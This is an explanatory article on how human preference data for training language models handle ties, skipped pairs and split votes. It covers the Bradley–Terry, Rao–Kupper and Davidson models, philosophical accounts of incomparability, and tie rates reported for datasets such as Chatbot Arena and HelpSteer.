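# Ties and missing labels in human preference data, and Bayesian models of preference strength

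## Pairwise comparisons and the records that name no winner

Preference data record which of two things people like better. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use these data to train their models to give responses that people find good. Each record starts with a prompt, such as a user's question. Language models write two responses, and an annotator, who may be a paid worker or a website visitor, reads both and says which is better. This is called a pairwise comparison. Statisticians used the method long before chatbots existed, on wines and football teams among other things. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write that the method is appealing because people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score.

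Many comparisons yield no winner. An annotator may call the two responses equally good or skip the question, and two annotators may disagree. Annotators also never see most of the possible pairs. These cases don't fit the typical dataset, which Pukdee and colleagues describe as a set of triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. A triplet cannot record that neither response won, and the probability model behind most training methods doesn't allow for that outcome either.

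### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. It supposes that every response has a reward, an unobserved number that stands for how good annotators find it. Only the reward difference d, the reward of the first response minus that of the second, affects the answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

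If the rewards are equal, d = 0 and e^0 = 1, so the probability is 1/2, or 0.50. If the first response's reward is one unit higher, e^(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. If it is one unit lower, the probability is 0.27. The curve flattens as d grows. Raising d from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds fewer than three.

Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves d unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. A reward of 5 is meaningful only relative to the other response's reward. The probabilities of "first" and "second" always sum to one, so the model gives ties zero probability. When two responses are perfectly matched (d = 0), it predicts that half the annotators will pick each one and none will call them equal.

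Real data may not fit the model. If most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three rewards can reproduce the pattern. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model to such data still recovers the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones, on an average that weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The order in which responses are shown can also affect the choice. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) study language models that act as judges, and add a term to d for the response the judge sees first. With a term of 0.5, a judge would pick the first of two evenly matched responses 62% of the time.

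### Reward models and direct preference optimization

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a reward. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, built theirs by adding a layer to a language model that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They fitted it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each triplet, the training program computes both rewards, subtracts the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's to get d, and records a loss of −log P. At d = 1 the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the rejected response's reward is higher by 1, then d = −1 and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the total loss through repeated small changes to the network. Developers can then use the reward model to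 score new responses, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov and colleagues) uses the same triplets but needs no separate reward model. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) retrace the derivation in *TODO*. The reinforcement learning step normally maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. For the language model that maximizes this objective exactly, the reward of a response equals β · log(new probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where β sets the weight of the penalty. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels in d, the difference between their rewards. DPO can therefore compute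 d from the language model's own probabilities, put it into the same −log P loss, and adjust the language model directly. Suppose β = 0.1, and training has made the preferred response ten times as probable without changing the probability of the rejected one. Then d = 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23, and the implied probability of the annotator's choice is 0.56. Further training would push that probability higher, because every DPO update favours the response in the "preferred" column, however small the difference between the two responses.

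### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Maximum likelihood gives one best value for each reward but no measure of how far to trust it. Bayesian methods give a probability distribution over the possible values. They start from a prior, which is the distribution over the unknown quantity before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed answer under each candidate value. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution after taking the data into account.

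For example, suppose d can only be −1, 0 or 1, each with equal prior probability, and one annotator prefers the first response.

| Value of d | Prior | Likelihood of "first is better" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

One vote has moved the odds towards the first response, but the preference is still uncertain. If a second annotator agrees, the probability that d = 1 rises to 0.62. TrueSkill, a rating system for matching players on Xbox Live, works on the same principle. As Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, its prior is a bell curve over each player's skill instead of a distribution over three values, the result of a match supplies the likelihood, and the posterior becomes the player's new rating.

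### Four records without a winner

Four different events can leave a comparison without a winner. The rows below are invented examples for the prompt "Suggest a name for a grey cat".

| Record | Response A | Response B | Annotator | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared tie | Ash | Smoky | No. 14 | "Equally good" |
| Skip | Ash | Flint | No. 14 | Saw the pair, gave no answer |
| Pair never shown | Ash | Pebble | None | None |
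| Even split | Smoky | Flint | Nos. 14 and 22 | No. 14: A. No. 22: B |

A table with columns for the prompt, the winner and the loser has no place for the declared tie, since putting "Ash" in the winner's column would assert a preference that annotator 14 denied having. Guo and colleagues reproduce such a case from a widely used training set, in which two answers about the founder of the Royal Ballet both have a quality score of 8.5, yet one is listed as preferred and the other as dispreferred. The skipped pair and the pair never shown have no winner or loser to enter, and once someone leaves them out, readers can't tell from the table whether a missing pair was skipped or never shown.

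One could record the even split as two rows, Smoky over Flint and Flint over Smoky, but those rows would not show that the votes came from different people. According to Tang and colleagues, the ranking website Chatbot Arena has processed a single voter's draw as one win and one loss, so a reader who sees two contradictory rows cannot tell whether two people disagreed or one person declared a tie. A single language model acting as a judge can also produce contradictory rows, because such models sometimes reverse their verdict when the two responses swap places.

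Annotators can declare a tie only if the question allows it. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, let its human annotators choose either response or a tie. Wang and colleagues used a forced choice for HelpSteer2-Preference because they wanted annotators to commit to a preference and look closely at small differences. The scale ran from "much better" through "better" to "slightly better" on each side, and the only other answer was a code for cases where neither response was valid. Disagreement between annotators can still produce a tie in this format. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to zero even though two of the three annotators favoured the same response.

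Skipped pairs and pairs never shown both count as missing labels because they have no answer. A declared tie is one answer, and an even split consists of two opposing answers. In the toy calculation, which starts with equal probabilities for d = −1, 0 and 1, one vote for each side raises the probability of d = 0 from 0.33 to 0.39, because opposite votes are most probable when the responses are evenly matched. A missing label adds no likelihood, so the three probabilities stay the same, at least if the reason it is missing has nothing to do with the quality of the responses. The Bradley–Terry model can't be used to update on a declared tie, because it gives that answer no probability under any value of d.

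### How common ties are

Some published tie counts are based on scores from models rather than people. UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset, has about 383,000 pairs of responses scored for quality by OpenAI's GPT-4. Guo and colleagues found equal scores in 17.0% of these pairs and in 12.1% of those in the smaller "binarized" version. GPT-4 scored each response on several criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and these ties are pairs with equal weighted totals, not pairs that GPT-4 labeled as ties.

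Tie rates are higher in human votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor picks one or declares a tie. Guo and colleagues found that 29.4% of the votes in the LMSYS Chatbot Arena conversations dataset were ties. Tang and colleagues examined three later collections of human votes, with 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of search agents and 30,000 of models that read images. They report that roughly 30 to 40% of the votes in each collection are ties.

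*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a much lower tie rate from the same website, a median of 11.4%. It computes a rate for each pair of models with at least 200 decisive votes and takes the median of those rates, whereas the other counts pool all votes. Chatbot Arena has also offered a "both are bad" button, and counting those votes as ties could change the rate substantially. Among model pairs that were nearly even on decisive votes, the median was 21.1%, so the rate also depends on which models are compared.

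The wording of the question may matter more than any of this. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in seven languages, asked human annotators to compare responses on overall quality and on single criteria. For overall quality, ties made up 13.8% of the English judgments, 2.0% of the Hindi and 33.5% of the Urdu. For safety, they made up between 85.5% and 99.0% in every language. Two harmless responses about cooking are equally safe, so an annotator who calls them tied is judging accurately. A tie rate is nearly meaningless unless the criterion is reported with it. The differences between languages are harder to interpret because different people judged each one.

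Converting human ratings into pairwise judgments can also create ties that no human declared. *BayesJudge* (2026) converted ratings of machine-written summaries into 8,000 pairwise judgments, of which 1,175 (14.69%) were ties. The rate was 15.93% for experts and 13.94% for crowd workers, and *BayesJudge* concludes from this that both groups understand the tie option similarly. That conclusion seems too strong, because the conversion created the ties. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to compare responses directly, and the annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score. This suggests that equal ratings are a poor substitute for a declared tie. The 17.0% for UltraFeedback should be read with the same caution, though a model produced those scores.

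In forced-choice datasets, annotators cannot declare a tie, but their scores for a pair can average zero. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the researchers first removed pairs with wide disagreement. Of the remaining pairs, 22% averaged zero, and the researchers dropped these before training, which left 7,118. The larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 pairs with human annotations. The researchers released the zeros with the rest but did not train reward models on them. Zero was near the most common result in the multilingual part, while the other parts peaked at a clear preference for one side or the other. One contractor supplied the annotators for the multilingual part and another supplied the rest. The researchers suspect that one firm's training encouraged firmer judgments, although easier prompts could also explain the pattern.

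Counts of missing labels are less common. In HelpSteer2-Preference, fewer than 10% of samples had under three usable annotations, because annotators had skipped the task or marked the responses invalid. *TaP* found that in a sample of 300 comparisons, at most seven of a model judge's outputs contained no valid label. Pairs that were never shown are far more numerous. The 106,000 text comparisons that Tang and colleagues studied involved 55 models. If all 55 had responded to every prompt, each prompt would have produced 1,485 possible pairs, of which the visitor judged one.

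## What a tie can mean

An annotator who calls two responses tied may have any of several reasons. The invented pairs below illustrate five of them.

| Reading of the tie | Prompt | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | "Pick a card at random." | "The seven of clubs." | "The four of hearts." |
| Difference too small to notice | "Write a cover letter for a library job." | A 400-word letter | The same letter with one misspelled word |
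| Incomparability | "My dog died this morning. What do I do?" | Instructions for calling a vet and arranging a cremation | A kind, consoling message with no instructions |
| Both responses bad | "How many legs does a spider have?" | "Six." | "Ten." |
| Prompt too easy | "What is the capital of France?" | "Paris." | "It's Paris." |

The two cards are equally good answers, so d = 0. The cover letters are not quite equal, because the annotator would choose the correctly spelled one if they noticed the mistake. Some probability models account for unnoticed differences by predicting a tie whenever the difference is below a threshold.

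Of the two responses about the dog, one is far more useful and the other far kinder, and an annotator may have no way to weigh usefulness against kindness. Two options are incomparable when someone ranks neither above the other but doesn't consider them equally good. Setting d = 0 would misdescribe this pair because it would treat the responses as equally good.

The spider answers are equally bad and the Paris answers are equally good, but both pairs have d = 0, so a plain tie doesn't distinguish them. BigCodeArena, a website where people compare code written by language models, offers "Tie" and "Both Bad" as separate votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* discards both kinds in its analysis of the site. Discarding them is reasonable for estimating which model wins more often, but it removes the evidence that both models failed.

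The Paris answers are also equally good. Ties on easy prompts are a separate case because almost any two models would answer correctly, so a tie provides little information about the models. This matters when people use votes to rank models rather than to score responses.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a test that can show when tied responses are not equally good. Suppose someone adds to the practical response about the dog that many vets will collect the body, and the annotator prefers this new version to the old one. If the old version and the consoling message were equally good, the annotator should also prefer the new version to the consoling message. If the annotator still can't choose between the new version and the consoling message, the original two were not equally good.

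The philosopher Ruth Chang gave the small-improvement argument its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh revised in 2025, gives it three premises: A is neither better nor worse than B, A+ is better than A, and A+ is not better than B. It follows that A and B are not equally good either. In Joseph Raz's example from 1986, a person must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and making the legal career slightly better does not settle the choice.

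An older version of the argument is about preferences. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. This version applies more directly to annotators because it concerns what people prefer rather than which option is really better. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent, and that they are transitive, so that anything preferred to A is also preferred to whatever ties with A. Someone who answers as in the dog example violates at least one of these assumptions. That follows by logic alone, but examples about lawyers and clarinettists can't show how often real people answer this way.

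Annotators can also fail the test because they overlook small differences. Suppose an annotator notices only differences of at least one unit of reward. Response A is 0.6 units worse than B, so they call a tie. They notice that the improved version is 1.1 units better than A, but it is only 0.5 units better than B, so they call another tie. Both ties occur even though every response has an exact reward and all of them are comparable. A larger improvement would remove the ambiguity. Tied responses are less than one unit apart, so a version two units better than A must be more than one unit better than B. If the annotator still calls a tie, the threshold cannot be the reason.

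To run this test on real annotators, researchers would need the improved responses and would have to ask each question more than once, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. They cannot run it on Chatbot Arena's existing votes, because visitors there vote on whatever two models write.

### The vagueness objection

Some philosophers accept the pattern of answers but deny that it shows incomparability. "Better" may be vague in the way that "bald" is. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the practical response is better than the consoling one, worse or equally good. An annotator would then give the same answers to the small-improvement test as if the responses were incomparable. Nicolas Espinoza concludes in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that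 the test does not establish incomparability in the strict sense, because it cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness and incomparability cannot exist together. Since vagueness plainly exists, he rejects incomparability. His argument depends on a disputed principle about comparative words, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, published counterexamples weaken it. A simpler objection to incomparability is that an annotator who knew more about what grieving owners need might easily rank the two responses.

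Chang accepts that neither option is better and that the two are not equal, but argues that they can still be comparable. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, yet Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. She imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to the bad one, each slightly less creative than the last. If one small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Chang says the two artists are "on a par". Her critics dispute the argument, which has the familiar weakness that many small steps can add up to a large one.

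These accounts would lead to different ways of storing the judgment. If the annotator does not know which response is better, a range of values for d spanning zero could represent the uncertainty, and more information might narrow it. If the responses are incomparable, one could record the same range, but no value in it would be correct, so more votes would not help to find one.

None of the accounts supports recording the pair as equal, and doing so would also affect other pairs. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a paper on France's university admissions platform, treats indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of it. If an applicant is indifferent between courses a and c and ranks c above d, then a must also rank above d. If a and c are incomparable, ranking c above d doesn't determine how a compares with d. Similarly, if the two dog responses had equal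 rewards, the model would have to predict the same result for both against any third response.

### Weak reasons and conflicting reasons

The annotator in the dog example has strong reasons on each side, so "lack of information" is an odd description of their state. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call this state conflict and distinguish it from indifference, where the reasons on both sides are weak. They illustrate indifference with the choice of whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and conflict with a choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers.

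In their model, a person has several weighted priorities. The model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If the sum of the two totals is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum is large enough but the difference between the totals is small relative to the sum, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, the person prefers the option with the larger total.

The table below applies the model to the dog responses and to two similar thank-you notes, with invented numbers. The priorities are usefulness, which favours A, and kindness, which favours B. Each has a weight of 0.5. A person is indifferent if the sum is below 0.08, and a clear preference requires a difference of at least a quarter of the sum.

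| Pair | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Sum | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog responses | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.80 | 0 | Conflict |
| Dog responses, A improved | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Thank-you notes | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 | Indifference |
| Thank-you notes, A improved | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.05 | A preferred |

The same improvement settles the choice between the notes but leaves the dog responses in conflict, as expected from the small-improvement argument. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, which corresponds to d, so it treats the two original pairs identically. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and related models are a special case of their framework in which indifference and conflict have no effect on behaviour.

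Flanigan and Si propose a question with four answers: first, second, indifferent and conflicted. In simulations, a learning program needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision, even when a single button covered both indifference and conflict. The simulated people followed the model, however, so this result supports adding the extra answers only if real people behave similarly. Flanigan and Si also cite 1992 work by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir showing that difficult trade-offs can lead people to postpone a choice or make none. An annotator who is torn might therefore skip a pair instead of calling it a tie, and the conflict would appear in the data as a missing label.

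### Ties as evidence about models

Ranking websites usually treat a tie as a sign that two models are equally good. For example, in Elo, a rating system from chess, a model rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1,000, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If each update is 20 times the gap between the actual and expected scores, a draw lowers the stronger model's rating by 5.2 points and raises the weaker model's by the same amount. This seems wrong if the prompt was "What is the capital of France?", since the stronger model had no chance to do better.

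Tang and colleagues tested in October 2025 whether updating ratings on draws helps to predict votes. On each of three collections of Chatbot Arena votes, they ran four rating systems: Elo, the related Glicko-2, TrueSkill and a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every vote. Each system went through the votes in order, predicting a win, loss or draw before updating the ratings. The researchers then repeated the process without updating on draws, but still counted draws when measuring accuracy.

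Ignoring draws improved accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These are relative gains. For example, Elo's accuracy on search agents rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so using less data does not explain the gain. The effect is small, and draws might still be useful to a system that takes the difficulty of the prompt into account.

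To see which prompts produced draws, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. The risk ratio for a draw was 1.37 for the easiest prompts and 1.35 for the most objective ones. If 35% of votes were normally draws, a ratio of 1.37 would mean a rate of about 48%. This fits the idea that easy questions often end in draws because both models get them right, but the researchers relied on GPT-4.1's ratings and did not measure whether the responses were correct. The hardest prompts showed no significant excess of draws, though one might expect an excess if voters often called a draw because both responses were bad.

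Closeness in rating mattered much less. Draws were nearly as common between badly matched models as between well matched ones. The researchers divided all 106,000 text comparisons into tenths by the gap between the two models' ratings. Risk ratios for a draw stayed close to 1 except in the tenth with the widest gaps, where they fell to between 0.89 and 0.96.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, from January 2026, reports that model pairs with closer results tend to have more ties. It measures closeness by the margin, which is the distance between the win rate on decisive votes and 50%. Across model pairs, tie rate and margin have a correlation of −0.575.

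The paper also tests three ways of coding ties. Suppose model A gets 54 votes, model B gets 26 and 20 votes are ties. Dropping the ties gives A 54 of 80 votes, a margin of 0.175 over one half. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model, which fits the view that ties mean equality, gives A 64 of 100 votes and a margin of 0.14. The third coding, meant to be pessimistic, counts every tie as a loss for whichever model is listed first. If A is listed first, its share falls to 54% and its margin to 0.04, but if B is listed first, A's margin grows to 0.24.

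In the actual votes, the margin at the 10th percentile was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with ties counted as half votes, and 0.093 with the pessimistic coding. Smaller margins take more votes to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives the required numbers as 186, 300 and 385, but its formula, 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, yields about 149, 239 and 304. In both sets of figures, the pessimistic coding requires roughly twice as many votes as dropping ties.

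The two studies conflict partly because Tang and colleagues tried to predict single votes, while the feasibility study compared averages over hundreds of votes. Suppose close pairs of models tie 20% of the time and lopsided pairs 15%, with equal numbers of votes from each kind of pair. Closeness would predict a pair's tie rate perfectly, but its correlation with ties in single votes would be only 0.07, because most of the variation would come from the prompts and the voters.

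This can't be the whole explanation. The risk ratios for different rating gaps are also based on averages over many votes, so the difference between 20% and 15% in this example would show up in them. In the feasibility study, nearly even pairs had almost twice the median tie rate of all pairs, and a difference that large should have appeared in Tang and colleagues' results.

The studies also measured closeness differently. A rating combines a model's results against all its opponents, whereas the margin comes from the two models' direct contests. The feasibility study's main analysis has only 34 heavily sampled pairs. The two studies' overall tie rates differ widely, which suggests that they used different votes or counted different answers as ties. A single tie therefore seems to be poor evidence that two models are equally good, while a high tie rate over hundreds of votes is moderate evidence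 that they are close.

Even ties on easy prompts are informative for a reward model, because two correct answers to a question about the capital of France should get nearly equal rewards, whichever models wrote them.

### Shared ties and split votes

A group of annotators can also fail to produce a winner because its members prefer different responses. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish this from a tie that several annotators share, which they describe as shared indifference. One of their examples of disagreement is a request for five blue cocktails. One response begins with the first recipe and the other with a friendly introduction, and two annotators, neither of them indifferent, chose opposite winners. "Shared indifference" may be too narrow a description of shared ties, though, since several annotators could all call a tie because each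 felt torn.

Averaging annotators' scores hides the difference between disagreement and a tie, since scores of −2 and 2 average to zero, just as two declared ties do. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual answers in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the responses in each of 12,000 pairs separately, so the paper infers preferences from the differences between ratings. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone gave a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

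The researchers then labeled the causes of disagreement in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most common cause was a difference in length, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model described itself as a server while the other displayed a command prompt. Factual mistakes and other errors contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These percentages are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, but most of the disagreement seems to reflect differences in taste or interpretation rather than carelessness.

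Zhang and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the pairs, and measured how often it named a winner.

| Annotators' answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferred different responses | 73.8% | 57.3% |

In MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs people disagreed on as about pairs they agreed on, but much less decisive about ties. The contrast is weaker in HelpSteer2, where a "tie" means equal ratings rather than an answer the annotator gave.

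Ordinary reward models have a similar difficulty because they assign each response one number. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to predict a bell curve for each response, centred on the average reward and wider when people differ more. Two narrow curves with nearly the same centre would suggest a shared tie, while wide curves would suggest a split vote. Given one MultiPref pair with strongly diverging preferences and one without, the new model ranked the diverging pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model, with small reward differences taken as a sign of disagreement, did so 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The two models were equally good at predicting which response people preferred. The bell curves therefore captured some information about disagreement that a single reward misses, but the new model would still misrank many individual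 pairs.

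## Probability models that include ties

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties, so learning from them requires a model with a third outcome. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published one in 1967, and R. R. Davidson published another in 1970. Both models keep the reward difference d and add a tie parameter, ν (nu), which sets how often annotators call evenly matched responses a tie. Researchers also fit these models to chess games, football matches and votes on chatbots, where the reward belongs to a player, team or chatbot instead of a single response.

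### Rao and Kupper's threshold

The Bradley–Terry model can be read as a description of imperfect perception, in which the annotator perceives d plus a random error and picks the first response if the sum is above zero. If the error follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

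Rao and Kupper added a threshold. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount, they reasoned that some judges' perception is not sharp enough to detect small differences. Call the threshold t. The annotator names the first response only if the perceived difference is above t, names the second only if it is below −t, and otherwise calls a tie. The first response therefore needs an extra t to win, and d − t takes the place of d in the Bradley–Terry formula. Writing ν for e^t gives:

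P(first) = 1 / (1 + ν·e^(−d))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + ν·e^d)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · P(first) · P(second)

The third line is one minus the sum of the first two. If t = 0, then ν = 1, the probability of a tie is zero, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

With ν = 3, the threshold is log 3, or about 1.10. For two equally good cover letters, the annotator picks each with probability 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 and calls a tie with probability 8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.50.

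The error can be normal instead of logistic. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that this gives a model Glenn and David published in 1960. Researchers can also combine the threshold with a term that favours whichever response comes first. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) applies this kind of model to English football, where the term represents home advantage.

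### Davidson's geometric mean

Davidson based his model on Duncan Luce's choice axiom rather than a theory of perception. The axiom requires the odds of "first" against "second" to depend only on the two rewards. P(first) / P(second) must therefore equal e^d whether or not annotators can also call a tie, which is not the case in Rao and Kupper's model.

Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. These two requirements determine the whole model. By the choice axiom, P(second) is P(first) · e^(−d), so the geometric mean is P(first) · e^(−d/2). Calling the constant of proportionality 2ν, and making the three probabilities sum to one, gives:

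P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν·e^(−d/2))

P(second) = e^(−d) · P(first)

P(tie) = 2ν·e^(−d/2) · P(first)

*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists several convenient properties of this model. In a maximum likelihood fit, the expected number of ties equals the number observed, and each competitor's expected wins plus half its expected ties equal the observed total. If every pair meets equally often, the model ranks competitors in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. This gives some support to counting a tie as half a vote for each side, though Chatbot Arena does not pair its models evenly.

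Chen and colleagues include a factor of 2 when they write Davidson's tie parameter, while Firth and colleagues leave it out, so the same number can mean different things in different papers. The table shows how to read each version.

| Version | Value that rules out ties | Tie rate for equal responses | Value that gives 20% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 1 | (ν − 1) / (ν + 1) | 1.5 |
| Davidson, with the factor of 2 | 0 | ν / (1 + ν) | 0.25 |
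| Davidson, without it | 0 | ν / (2 + ν) | 0.5 |

With a tie parameter of 1, Rao and Kupper's model therefore predicts no ties, while Davidson's predicts ties in half or a third of evenly matched contests.

### The same pair under both models

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that equal responses tie half the time. They assumed these values rather than estimating them from annotators' answers. The next table uses the same values and the version of Davidson's model with the factor of 2. "Win" means the first response wins.

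| d | Model | Win | Tie | Loss | Odds of win against loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rao–Kupper | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 0 | Davidson | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 4.35 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 2.72 |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 0.870 | 0.114 | 0.016 | 53.3 |
| 3 | Davidson | 0.668 | 0.298 | 0.033 | 20.1 |

At d = 1, the odds of a win against a loss in Davidson's model are e, or 2.72, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In Rao and Kupper's model they are 4.35, because the threshold removes a larger share of the losses than of the wins. When an annotator misjudges the better response as worse, the perceived difference is usually small, and most small differences count as ties.

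The odds matter to anyone who drops ties and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes. Suppose the true value of d is 1. If Davidson's model is right, 73% of those votes favour the better response and the estimate of d is correct, apart from sampling error. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, 81% do, and the estimate would be log 4.35, or 1.47. The overestimate grows with the threshold, so two groups of annotators with identical preferences could appear to differ in preference strength only because one group calls ties more readily.

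Rao and Kupper's model attributes ties to limited perception, so ν describes the annotator, and a more discerning annotator should call fewer ties. Davidson's formula does not assume any particular cause of ties. When ν = 1, it happens to give the same probabilities as an annotator who makes two independent Bradley–Terry judgments, each based on half of d, and calls a tie if they conflict. Neither extension represents incomparability, and the Bradley–Terry model does not either.

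### Checking the models against data

Researchers could test the models' different predictions about the odds by showing the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, one with a forced choice and the other with a tie option. Davidson's model predicts the same ratio of wins to losses in both groups, while Rao and Kupper's predicts a more lopsided ratio in the group with the tie option, provided that annotators in the forced-choice group follow even a faint impression. For pairs with d = 1 and ν = 3, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that the stronger response wins 73% of decisive votes in the forced-choice group and 81% in the other, and about 400 decisive votes per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

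Existing votes can also be used to test which model fits better. Rao and Kupper's model makes the share of ties proportional to the share of wins times the share of losses, while Davidson's makes it proportional to the square root of that product. With the values in the table, when one side takes 81% of the decisive votes, the predicted tie rates are 42% for Rao–Kupper and 44% for Davidson, a difference too small to detect in most datasets. When one side takes 98%, the predicted rates are 11% and 21%. Lopsided pairs are therefore the most useful for this test, although people collecting comparisons often concentrate on close ones.

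Rao and Kupper's paper and Davidson's paper both analyzed a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, but the data do not show which model is better. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted versions of both models extended to the seven answers that the secretaries could give, and both fitted well. Only 43 of the 300 judgments were "no preference", with between two and six for each pair of brands.

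A larger dataset in Cattelan's review raises doubts about an assumption the models share, that one value of ν suits every pair. In Vienna, 303 economics students said which of two foreign universities they would rather visit, for each pair among six. Cattelan fitted the normal version of the threshold model and estimated a threshold of 0.153, which implies that two equally attractive universities should tie about 12% of the time. Three of the contests were close:

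| Pair | Chose the first | No preference | Chose the second | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, St. Gallen | 135 | 28 | 140 | 9% |
| St. Gallen, Barcelona | 144 | 25 | 134 | 8% |
| Milan, Barcelona | 104 | 67 | 132 | 22% |

Students were more than twice as likely to have no preference between Milan and Barcelona as between either of them and St. Gallen. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large. The students may have seen Milan and Barcelona as similar places to spend a semester, which is different from finding them equally appealing. Under Davidson's model, the number of ties divided by the geometric mean of wins and losses should be the same for every pair, but it ranges from 0.14 to 0.57 across the 15 pairs.

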